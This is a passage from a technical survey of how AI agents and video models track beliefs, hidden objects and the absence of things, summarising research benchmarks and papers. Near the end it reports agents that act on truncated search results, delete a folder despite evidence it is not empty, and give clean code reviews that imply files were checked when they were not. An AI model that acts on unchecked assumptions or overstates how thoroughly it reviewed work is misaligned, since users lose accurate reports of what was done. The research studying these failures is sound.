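Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the belief state meets the conditions on the internal state, and that any representation meeting the first two of those conditions contains at least as much information. But a complete transcript, which the agent updates by adding a line, meets every condition except the one that requires a probability distribution. The axioms therefore make the belief state the most compact option, but they don't show that a transcript is inadequate. Meeting the axioms also doesn't make an agent good. An agent that always opens the left door meets all four axioms if it has the engine attached, because its choice never depends on anything else in its history. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that their central theorem does not make the language model's choices optimal.

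Comparing the engine with the same model reading its full transcript could test the fourth premise, but Chattopadhayay and Halder did not run that comparison. They describe in their abstract six rival agents, ten ablations (runs with one component removed or changed) and a replication on an open model. According to their results section, the budget for model calls covered only two of the rivals, three of the ablations and no replication. One of the two rivals saw only the latest observation, and the other kept a belief summary that it wrote itself. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

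In the tiger problem, the agent with the engine succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes, and each of its two rivals succeeded in 32. Both rivals always opened a door after the first reading, while the agent with the engine listened another 1.45 times on average. This fits the theory, but the agent that wrote its own summary never had a second reading to combine with the first, so the test gives little evidence of how well a model tracks beliefs in words. The engine's advantage is also uncertain, because the same configuration succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes (84%) when it was rerun for the ablations, close to the rivals' 80%.

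Removing the correction step left the belief stuck at 50–50, and 23 of 25 episodes ran out of time with the agent still listening. Removing the prediction step did no visible harm, because listening doesn't move the tiger. An earlier version of the paper left out the prediction step by mistake, and this experiment would not have revealed the error.

The other task was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, with scans that sometimes gave wrong results. The agent that summarised its beliefs in words had the highest average score on this task, though the differences could be due to chance. The engine's agent used about a third more text than that agent, and its probabilities were less accurate.

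### Beliefs in words, lists and scores

The engine needs numerical values for T and O, and for most tasks nobody has them. *PABU* (2026) gives this as the reason agents fall back on the full transcript: an ideal mapping from history to belief exists in principle but is unknown in practice. Several designs therefore approximate the belief state.

*Agent-BRACE* splits the agent into two small language models. One keeps a list of short claims about the world, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown", and revises the list after every observation. The other chooses actions using the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the transcript. Training rewards both models for finishing the task and also rewards the belief model for claims that match the true state of the game.

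*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and gives it a program it can query. If the agent asks where the mug is, the program lists the places where it could still be, with a probability for each. The program starts with equal probabilities for every place where the game can put a mug. When the agent looks somewhere and finds no mug, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. In the drawer example this would give 0%, 50% and 50%, which is correct only if the agent never misses an object that is there.

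*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about an agent's long-term notes. If a web service times out several times because the agent has hit a rate limit, a conventional memory stores "the service has failed". The agent then stops using the service and never discovers the real cause. Belief Memory instead keeps several candidate conclusions, each with a score p. A new observation that supports a conclusion with strength Δ raises its score to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. Starting from 0.7, one more observation of strength 0.7 gives 0.91, and another gives about 0.97. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the score drops to 0.25, regardless of how many observations supported it before.

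Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not probabilities. The scores need not add up to 1, a language model estimates each Δ, and every new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9 no matter how weak its evidence is.

| Design | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-BRACE* | Average success in three text games: 72.8% against 58.3% for a trained agent with the transcript (3-billion-parameter model), and 79.3% against 74.0% (4 billion) | A second model to train and run, and more steps per game; prompt length stays almost constant |
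| Kumar and colleagues | More reward within the action limit for all three models tested, when combined with a check for invalid actions | Hand-written states and update rules for each game, plus the agent's queries |
| Liao and colleagues | Success in household tasks: 59.9% against 54.0% for the best rival memory and 22.4% with no memory | Extra processing to write and merge entries; fewer tokens per answer than competing memories in a conversation test |

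*Agent-BRACE* compares its belief agent with a transcript agent, which the Belief-State Engine paper does not do, and the belief agent did better on average. But its belief model also received training signals about the true state, which the transcript agent did not. Without those signals, the larger belief agent fell to 60.8%, well below the transcript agent, while the smaller one stayed well above it at 71.3%. The larger transcript agent also did better in the cooking game, 75.5% to 69.0%. Explicit beliefs seem to help a weak model most, but two model sizes are too few to establish that.

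The certainty labels were not very accurate either. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The belief model's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, which is still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. This is partly because the scoring treated "unknown" as a probability of zero, and so penalised an admission of ignorance as if it were a denial.

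Kumar and colleagues also found smaller gains where the model was already good at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve most tasks in two of the three games without help, so the belief program saved it only a few steps in those games. The gains were substantial in the third, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells ahead of it.

Some of the improvement came from information the agent couldn't have gotten otherwise. In one household task, the agent had to heat an egg the game had placed in the garbage can. Without the belief program, Sonnet used up its actions searching the fridge, countertops, shelves and drawers. With the program, it got a list of every place this game puts eggs, and it found the egg after trying the more likely places. A version that only remembered what the agent had seen did worse than the full program, but it also lacked the list. The experiment therefore doesn't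 separate the benefit of good record-keeping from the benefit of prior knowledge of the game.

The household result for Belief Memory is limited in a different way, because the memory held general lessons rather than beliefs about the home the agent was in. Liao and colleagues had built it before the test from expert runs of other tasks. When they kept only the top conclusion for each question, success fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. This drop is weaker evidence for keeping alternatives than its size suggests, because several rival memories that store single conclusions scored well above 28.7%. In a more direct test, they planted 102 wrong entries in the memory and then supplied a mix of correct and misleading observations. Belief Memory recovered the right conclusion nearly twice as often as a memory with one conclusion per question.

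An agent can keep track of alternatives without attaching numbers to them. When Liao and colleagues kept every candidate but hid the scores from the agent, success fell only to 51.8%. Kumar and colleagues made some hiding places much more likely than others and gave one agent the possible places without their probabilities. It eventually did about as well as one that had the probabilities, but took longer to get there. In *Agent-BRACE*, reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered performance by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger. So a designer who can't supply good probabilities should still have the agent keep a list of what remains possible.

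### The list of states and the sensor model

All of these methods can go wrong if the list of possibilities is incomplete. If the robot looks once into each of the three drawers and finds nothing, the formula returns each drawer to 33%, and the robot could go on searching forever. If the list also included "somewhere else", with a starting probability of 10%, that probability would rise to 36% after one round of failed looks and to 74% after two. This is how a belief state can support a claim of absence. But a state with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the robot sees, unless the model allows the world to change into it. The egg list worked because it matched the game's rules exactly. In a real kitchen, the same list would exclude any place its author hadn't thought of.

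Errors in the sensor model are harder to notice. If a robot assumes that its looks never miss, when they actually miss 20% of the time, one search in five ends with all three drawers at zero probability, and the correction step divides by zero. The Belief-State Engine logs this as a sign that its model may be wrong. But a robot that assumes a 99% detection rate gets no such warning. After one failed look, it gives drawer 1 a probability of 0.5%, when the correct figure is 9%.

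The formula also assumes that each look has an independent chance of finding the cup. If the cup is under a cloth, the next look will miss it for the same reason. After two failed looks, the formula gives drawer 1 a probability of 2%, but if the second look was certain to fail whenever the first did, the probability should still be 9%. Software agents face the same problem when they repeat a search with a misspelled name. The proper fix is to include "under a cloth" or "misspelled" in the state, so that the model can represent the shared cause of the failures.

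The list of possible states grows quickly as unknowns are added. Six machines that may or may not be vulnerable give 64 states, and thirty files that may or may not exist give over a billion. Keeping a separate distribution for each object avoids this growth. Tracking ten objects across twenty places then takes 200 numbers instead of about ten trillion, but the agent can no longer represent that a cup and its saucer are in the same place when it doesn't know which place that is.

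Robots that map buildings often use factor graphs, which break one large probability distribution into many small constraints between positions and measurements. Carrying the uncertainty of learned perception into the higher layers of these maps is an open problem, according to *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026). Until robots can do that, the planner may read a record that omits the object detector's error rate.

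A wrong model of actions can remove a planner's reason to check their results. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a planner working on belief states seems to earn reward merely for believing that things have gone well, which they justify because the belief comes from a correct model. If the model gives the "turn off lights" command a 100% success rate, the planner counts the lights as off as soon as it sends the command. No observation consistent with the model could change that belief, so the planner will never use an action to check the lights.

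An agent may be able to learn the model instead of getting it from a designer. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, a system that does this starting from a language model's general knowledge, without access to the true states. It performed about as well as an earlier system that had access to them while learning, though the evaluation covered only ten random seeds with three episodes each. An agent that cannot check its beliefs against the true state has to act to find out which are right, and Pinductor worked best when its planner placed extra weight on exploration. The earlier system did best without that extra weight.

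## Object permanence

The robot in the drawer example never concluded that the cup had stopped existing, no matter how often it failed to find it. Its designer had given it a list of possible states, and the cup had a location in every one. A model that learns from video gets no such list, so it has to learn that objects still exist somewhere when nothing is observing them. Psychologists call this belief object permanence.

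### What infants expect behind a screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants lack object permanence until about nine months. If an adult covers a toy with a cloth, a younger infant doesn't lift the cloth, even though it can lift cloths and grasp toys. Younger infants do look ahead along the path of a moving object that has gone out of sight, but Piaget thought they were only continuing an eye movement they had already begun.

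Searching under a cloth also requires an infant to combine two actions, which young infants find hard. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore devised a test that required only looking, reported in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). They showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box behind it. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, a trick with a one-way mirror made the screen appear to swing the full 180 degrees, through the box. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already grown bored with its motion. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood beside the screen, so neither motion was impossible, and the infants showed no overall preference.

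However, infants sometimes prefer a familiar sight that they haven't finished taking in, and the 180-degree swing was the familiar one. *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) varied which event infants saw first and found that looking times depended on how novel or familiar an event was, not on whether it was possible. The 1985 control counts against this explanation to some extent, since the full swing was just as familiar there, but control infants who saw the full swing first did initially look longer at it. The later *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size while infants saw identical outcomes that earlier events had made either expected or unexpected. Its results suggest that infants begin to represent hidden objects at a much later age, but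 the question remains open.

### Four cases that simpler abilities get wrong

Several weaker abilities can look like object permanence. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, point out that an infant could remember a toy without believing that it is anywhere now. An infant could also expect a ball to come out from behind a screen by extending its visible path, without believing that the ball is behind the screen in the meantime. To separate these abilities from object permanence, they discuss a test with two screens and a gap between them. A ball goes behind the first screen and a ball comes out from behind the second, but nothing crosses the gap. An observer with object permanence would conclude that these are two different balls.

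An observer could also get by on a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing moves while it is out of sight:

| What happens | What a simple rule predicts | What permanence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A screen drops in front of a resting ball | "Things stay where I last saw them": behind the screen | Behind the screen |
| A ball rolls behind a long screen | The same rule: where it went out of sight | Further along |
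| Someone shuts a ball in a box and carries the box away | The same rule: where the box used to be | In the box |
| Someone takes the ball out before shutting the box | "A box that held a ball still holds it": in the box | Outside the box |

Tracking visible objects doesn't help in any of these cases, because the object is no longer visible. In the first case, an agent with object permanence and one that only assumes nothing moves would give the same answer, so both would pass a test that uses only resting objects.

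*The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance* describes Piaget's hardest task. An adult hides an object in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly removes the object there and then shows the child the empty container. The child has to infer that the object is behind the screen.

### A hidden ball in V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta with two main parts. An encoder turns small patches of video into lists of numbers, called features. A predictor receives the features of the visible patches and estimates those of the hidden ones. If the model has object permanence, the estimate for a hidden patch should reflect the object behind it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this as follows:

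1. They made two versions of a simple animation. In both, a ball moves along a row at constant speed. At a set moment it carries on in one version and vanishes in the other. The versions are identical up to that moment and afterwards differ only in a strip along the ball's path.
2. They removed the strip from that moment on, gave the encoder the rest, and had the predictor estimate the strip's features, ẑ.
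3. They ran the encoder on both complete versions to get the true features of the strip with the ball, z₁, and without it, z₀.
4. For every 0.27 seconds of video, they checked whether ẑ was closer to z₁ or to z₀ in the place where the ball should be.

The last step computes the score e = (‖ẑ − z₀‖ − ‖ẑ − z₁‖) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖, where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two sets of features, a and b. The score is 1 if the estimate exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 if it matches the version without it, and 0 at the midpoint. A scene counts as "ball present" if e is above zero. Xie and Alanwar did this for 60 scenes without training the model further.

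They also repeated the test with the same strip removed but no ball ever drawn, to measure how often the predictor would produce a "present" result anyway. In the box scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, slides along and opens again. One control for these scenes used a box that had never held a ball, and another had the ball leave the picture just as the box closed. The table gives the percentage of scenes that counted as "ball present" for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2, by time since the ball was last visible or, for boxes, since the box closed.

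| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resting ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Resting ball, never drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving box that never held a ball | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of scenes with the moving ball present fell from 92% to zero within 0.27 seconds. The largest version of the model did little better, with a drop from 98% to 17%. A resting ball lasted longer, but copying the last visible features would have kept it in about 97% of scenes.

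The encoder's features still contained information about the ball. A simple classifier trained on them detected the ball in every scene and identified what was in a closed box with 91% to 100% accuracy for the 3.5 seconds tested. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same classifier to the predictor's output, it found the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball, so its results don't demonstrate a lasting memory. But the predictor had access to the same frames and made little use of them.

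The drop to zero was less abrupt than it looks, because the average score only moved from +0.014 to −0.030 and the threshold lay between those values. A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictor's output and was always stronger than in the control.

The way the test hides the ball also matters. V-JEPA 2 learned by filling in videos with about 90% of the picture hidden, whereas the test hid only a strip. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90%, the middle-sized version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two versions still lost it almost at once. Perhaps the predictor fills a gap from neighbouring patches when it can and uses earlier frames only when it can't. This would fit another of their results, in which showing the ball again at the end of the clip changed the estimate only in the time step right before it reappeared.

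### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar ran similar tests on two models that work differently. VideoMAE fills in missing pixels. Its large version kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and its base versions lost it immediately.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, from Nvidia, predicts the next piece of a video, so the test compared how likely it rated a ball or an empty space when the box opened. The model kept track of the ball when the box stayed still, but not when the box moved. With a still box, in 97% of scenes its ratings favoured the ball more than they did when the ball had left the picture as the box closed. With a moving box, the figure was 53%, about chance. In 90% of the moving-box scenes, the ratings did favour the ball more than they did for a box that had never held one, so the model had come to expect a ball somewhere in the scene but had not linked it to the box.

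### What 3,000 training steps changed

Next, Xie and Alanwar trained only V-JEPA 2's predictor, for 3,000 steps, on animations in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The trained predictor placed the ball in the box in every scene, for up to 2.93 seconds, and almost never placed it in the control boxes. The perfect score is less impressive because the training and test animations came from the same software. With real video as the background, the predictor still placed the ball in the box in 85% to 97% of scenes.

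They call what the predictor learned a prior, meaning an expectation that it brings to a scene. Their reason is that when the last few frames showed an empty strip, the trained predictor still put the ball there in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. The right answer is debatable, since a ball can't vanish at any point. Another version, trained on real videos with part of the picture hidden from some moment onwards, stopped putting the ball there by 0.8 seconds when the strip was empty.

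That version kept a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but it had learned that hidden objects stay still, and by 0.8 seconds its estimates mostly matched a ball that had stopped where it was last visible. By contrast, after longer training with V-JEPA 2's usual way of hiding patches, the smallest model now kept moving balls for over a second but still lost most resting ones.

Xie and Alanwar tested the case of the ball removed before the box shuts with real hands, adding an artificial coin to videos of people closing and opening a hand. The coin was either in the palm when the hand closed, removed 0.8 seconds earlier, or never there. A predictor trained without the second kind of clip predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that held one and in all of the hands that no longer did. It had learned that a coin seen in a hand will be seen there again. After they trained the encoder as well, with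 all three kinds of clip and some box animations, the model got every held-out case from the main set right. But that set had only eight hand closings, and only three of them had a version with the coin removed. On videos of magicians' hands, the model still predicted a coin in about 40% of the hands that no longer held one.

### A higher benchmark score without the belief

The IntPhys benchmark tests intuitive physics by showing a model possible and impossible versions of an event and checking whether its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Random guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% as released, even though it loses track of a moving ball almost as soon as the ball is hidden. The box training raised the score to 93.3%, which looks like evidence that learning about containers helped.

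To check, Xie and Alanwar repeated the training without the box task, using three kinds of animation. None of the resulting models reliably kept a ball in a closed box, but all of them scored higher on IntPhys than before:

| Training animations | IntPhys score | IntPhys score under a second scoring rule | Hidden moving ball kept at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
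| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

Under the first scoring rule, extra training on animations in which nothing moves raised the score about as much as extra training on normal motion, though it left the model far worse at keeping a moving ball. The model trained on real hands, by contrast, could tell a hand holding a coin from one that had lost it, but its IntPhys score was around 29%, well below chance. The benchmark score therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a model has the belief.

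The last row of the table also casts doubt on the ball test. The model in that row was trained on animations in which objects jump at random, which can hardly have taught it that objects persist, yet it kept the hidden ball in 58% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on their own animations, the test can't distinguish object permanence from familiarity with the animation style.

### Training a model to generate what comes next

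Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained on a much larger scale in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026). They built 150 kinds of animated scene, 90 about hidden objects and the rest about solid objects that block, drop or collide. They made 1.5 million clips from these scenes and trained a 16-billion-parameter model, based on Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano, to generate the second half of each clip from the first.

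Twenty people then compared the trained model's videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video. The trained model came third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip directly. In one scene, a ball lies under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which then makes a half turn. The trained model's video showed the cup now at the back being lifted to reveal the ball. The video from Seedance 2.5, a commercial model that came fourth, showed the table turning correctly but the cup at the front being lifted.

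The ranking is only indirect evidence about permanence. Raters also judged how natural the motion looked and how well it matched the text description, and the exam used the same 150 kinds of scene as the training. Zhang and colleagues add that the models differ in design, so training may not account for the whole gap. Comparing the trained model with the untrained Cosmos3-Nano would have been more informative.

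### Shell games

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. The viewer has to believe that the ball moves with its cup and keep track of that cup. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text. With three cups or cards and five swaps, every existing model they tested scored near the 33% expected from guessing.

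Most of the models were almost perfect when nobody moved the cups, but this is weak evidence of object permanence because the task requires little more than remembering the opening frames. A single swap sharply reduced accuracy. Two Gemini 3 models had trouble even without swaps, because they described a series of swaps that never happened. Both models answered correctly when Liu and Lee asked them where the ball was at the start.

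An earlier benchmark had hidden this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the benchmark's real cup games, but some of them used transparent or mismatched cups, so a model could find the right cup from a single frame. On the games with three identical cups and at least one swap, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%.

Liu and Lee also prove that, under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos unless it writes down intermediate steps. This limit can't explain why models failed with three cups and one swap, where the difficulty was seeing the swap at all. Writing down steps did help, though. A model they trained to write out each object's path scored above 90%.

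That skill didn't carry over to real videos. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, found that the same model was back at chance on real cup games. Newer commercial models do much better:

| Model | Synthetic cups | Synthetic cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | 40% | 36% |
| Liu and Lee's trained model | 92% | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68% |
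| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open model) | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with a tracker | 100% | 100% | 52% |

GPT-6.1 scored 91% on mirror images of the real games, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

The tracker in the last row follows every cup through the shuffle but can't identify which one hides the ball. The language model only has to identify which cup hid the ball just after the ball disappeared, then read that cup's final position from a written summary of the tracks. This divides the work much as anchoring does, with the language model identifying the object once and the tracker following it. However, the method lowered GPT-6.1's score on the real games from 93% to 71%.

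### Denying what was seen and asserting what nobody can know

An agent without object permanence would deny things it has good reason to believe. After putting the keys in a drawer and shutting it, a household robot might report that there were no keys, or look for them in another room.

An agent whose sense of object permanence is too rigid makes the opposite mistake and assumes that nothing has changed since it last looked. It would report that the keys are still in the drawer after the whole family has been using the drawer all day, or expect a bath to be half full because that was the level when it left the tap running. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* by Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tests video models on such processes, including pouring water and melting ice, by turning the camera away or blocking the view. It finds that the models have trouble separating what happens from what is visible.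 *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examines 9,600 videos from 23 models and finds that when the camera returns to something, that thing usually continues from the state it was in when the camera turned away. Increasing one model from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters made its score for the state on return slightly worse.

The coin experiment showed that training that rewards only "still there" can stop an agent from treating unseen objects as gone but lead it to assume they haven't moved or changed. To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to keep the object in its picture of the world while allowing for the possibility that it has moved or changed. How quickly the agent should lose trust in an old sighting depends on what could have moved or changed the object.

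These tests all evaluate video models, not complete agents. Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 made for robot planning. An agent can also keep a record outside its video model, such as a transcript that still contains "put the keys in the drawer" after the drawer is shut. But the agent also has to use the record. When Yang and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen model the tracker's summary together with the video of the shuffle, its accuracy on the synthetic cup game fell from 100% to 38% because it relied on its own interpretation of the video.

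## Claims that something is absent

An agent that keeps believing in hidden objects also needs a way to conclude that something isn't there. A robot can support the claim "there is a cup in this kitchen" with a single sighting, even if it has searched little of the room. To support "there is no cup in this kitchen", it must have checked every place a cup could be, and been likely to notice one in each. Otherwise, a cup could still be in an unopened cupboard or under a cloth.

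A robot can truthfully report "I found no cup" whether it searched the kitchen or never went in. In the drawer calculation, a failed search lowered the probability only for the drawer the robot had opened. If an agent writes "no cup" in its notes whether or not it searched, it can't tell later which places it has ruled out.

A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the agent has covered more of the search area and is more likely to notice what it is looking for. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that a folder contains a defect, which is equally likely to be in any file. The agent reads a fraction c of the files, and spots the defect with probability d if it reads the file that contains it. If it finds nothing, the probability that the defect exists becomes p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd). With p = 50% and d = 80%, finding nothing in 40 of 100 files lowers the probability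 only to 40%, while finding nothing in all 100 lowers it to 17%. If the agent never missed a defect but read only 40 files, the probability would still be 38%.

### Free space as evidence

Many robots keep an occupancy grid, a map that divides space into small cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. *Not Seeing is Also Believing* (Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2014) used such a grid as evidence about objects. When a depth camera measures the distance to a surface, the space between the camera and the surface must be empty, so no object can be there. The space behind the surface remains unobserved. The grid therefore distinguishes space that the robot has observed to be empty from space it has not observed.

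In one of their examples, the world is a row of ten cells containing an object three cells long, which the robot has never seen. The object could start in any cell from 1 to 8. If the robot observes that cells 5, 6 and 7 are free, the object can't start in cells 3 to 7, which leaves only 1, 2 and 8. The general rule for a possible position x is:

P(x | z, w) ∝ P(x | z) · ∏ⱼ P(mⱼ = 1 | wⱼ) / ψ

Here z stands for sightings of the object and w for observations of the cells. The product covers the cells that the object would fill at x, mⱼ = 1 means that cell j is occupied, and ψ is the probability that a cell is occupied before the robot looks. If ψ is 0.3, a cell with a 1% chance of being occupied divides the weight of a position by 30, but a cell with a 99% chance multiplies it by only 3.3. A free cell counts against every position where the object would fill it, but an occupied cell is weaker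 evidence for those positions because something else could be filling it.

Wong and colleagues also tried this on a real robot. A board hid most of a toy train, and the robot had to work out whether the train had one car or two. It initially assigned a probability of 43% to one car. After somebody moved the board, the camera detected free space where a second car would have been, which ruled out the longer train. The robot could reach the same conclusion with the board in place by sweeping its arm through the hidden space without hitting anything.

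The method assumes that objects stay still and that the robot knows its own position. It also depends on the sensor, since a depth camera may see straight through a drinking glass and report free space. (An anchor's life value falls on similar grounds.)

### The closed-world assumption and its local form

A software agent can't see gaps where files are missing, so it needs to know whether a tool has shown it everything. Databases traditionally use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not in the records as false. Under this assumption, if Ann isn't on a company's staff list, she doesn't work there. Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues point out in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources* that this is valid only where the database has complete knowledge, and that many sources are complete for only part of their subject. The open-world assumption instead treats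 anything missing as unknown.

Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption suits an agent that explores as it works. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent would conclude that a folder it had never opened was empty. Under the open-world assumption, it could list everything in the folder, not find a file, and still have to treat the file as possibly there, unless it stored a separate fact for every possible file name.

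Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this problem for a "softbot", a software agent that carried out tasks by typing UNIX commands. Their planner kept one database of facts and another of statements about where those facts were complete. The statement LCW(Φ), for "local closed world", means that every true instance of Φ is already among the stored facts. To answer a question, the agent does the following:

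1. If the fact is in the first database, return the value stored there, true or false.
2. If it is missing but a completeness statement covers it, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

Suppose the agent uses the command "ls -a" to list everything in the directory /tex and sees two files, paper.tex and proofs.tex. It stores both names, along with a statement that these are the only files in /tex.

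| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | True | The listing includes it |
| Is notes.tex in /tex? | False | The listing is complete and doesn't include it |
| Is notes.tex in /papers? | Unknown | The agent hasn't listed /papers |
| Is there a notes.tex anywhere on the disk? | Unknown | The agent has listed only one directory |
| Is any file in /tex over 5,000 words long? | Unknown | The listing shows names, not word counts |

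Golden and colleagues emphasise that the agent is not assuming anything here, because it ran a command that returns exhaustive information. Without "-a", "ls" leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, so its output wouldn't justify the second answer for a file called ".notes".

Claims about "all" of something are also claims of absence. "All the files in /tex are write-protected" means that /tex contains no unprotected file. When such a claim is the goal, the planner can first get a complete list of the files and then deal with each one.

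The softbot also used the completeness statements to decide when to stop looking. On 14 file-handling problems that all had solutions, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without them. On another 22 problems, 9 of which were impossible, it executed 55 steps with them and 724 without. To recognise that a search is impossible, an agent has to establish that no suitable file exists, and without the statements the softbot kept trying other ways to look.

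### How a complete list stops being complete

Golden and colleagues identify two ways an action can destroy such knowledge. The first is information loss. If the agent knows the length of every file in /papers and compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length. The second is domain growth. If the agent moves a file of unknown length into /papers, it no longer knows the length of every file there until it measures the new one. Moving a file out doesn't destroy this knowledge, because the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

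These rules cover only changes that the agent makes or learns about. If another program saves notes.tex into /tex just after the listing, the agent will go on answering "false". The planner assumed that such hidden changes don't happen, though the softbot gave its facts and completeness statements expiry times. Claims of absence are especially vulnerable to hidden changes, because any new file over 5,000 words can falsify "no file in /tex is over 5,000 words", while only the loss of paper.tex can falsify "paper.tex is in /tex".

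### Do language models tell "false" from "unknown"?

An LLM agent usually has no database of completeness statements, so the model has to judge from the text what a missing fact means. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can do this when the prompt states how to treat missing facts. In one case, the record states that Service F passed its unit tests, and that a service may deploy to production if it passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record contains no approval for Service F. The claim that Service F may deploy is therefore unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. A third version of the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and the right answer depends on whether the list covers the question.

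The table gives the results for six open-weight models. The second column covers only the 192 cases where the right answer depends on the rule, and counts a case only if the model got all three versions right. The last two columns are for the version with a list.

| Model | All questions | All three versions right | Said "false" when the list covered it | Said "unknown" when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
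| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

The scores in the first column make the models look better than they are, because an answerer that treated every missing fact the same way would still score 70%. The three models in the middle of the ranking were too cautious. They often answered "unknown" when the record was enough to answer the question. When the task was to approve, refuse or ask for more information, they asked in 21% to 23% of the cases where they should have refused. But DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes made the opposite mistake. In a test with two sources, about 30% of the time it took a claim's absence from the incomplete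 source as proof that the claim was false.

These prompts all specified which facts were complete. A working agent often has to find that out for itself, and a shortened list can look just like a full one. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested agents on office tasks with search tools that return at most five results. In one failure, a search returned five calendar events and the agent assumed there were no others, although the tool's description stated the limit. Mistakes with these searches have become less common since 2024, but leading models still occasionally make them.

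Where an agent reads about a search tool's limit also affects whether it acts on an incomplete result. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a search that returned only the first matching reservation, so an agent that acted on it was assuming there were no others. Three of the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs when nothing mentioned the limit, in 38% to 81% when only the tool's description did, and in 3% to 14% when a note in the result did. Most earlier agents acted regardless. The drawback of the note was that the newest models held back about as often when there really was only one reservation. If the search returns every match, or a total count, an agent can act when there is only one reservation and stop when there are more.

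Agents were better at checking a claim of absence when the user stated it. In other tasks, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say that it is empty, when the folder's record shows one item. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably carried out such requests when the claim was true, agents went ahead despite the item in 28% of runs. They did so in 67% of runs when the user made the same request without calling the folder empty.

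### Clean reviews of files nobody opened

When an agent reviews a code repository and reports three problems, the user will usually assume there are no other serious ones. This implied claim of absence is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the code. Smyth and colleagues tested such reviews with the benchmark OverclaimBench.

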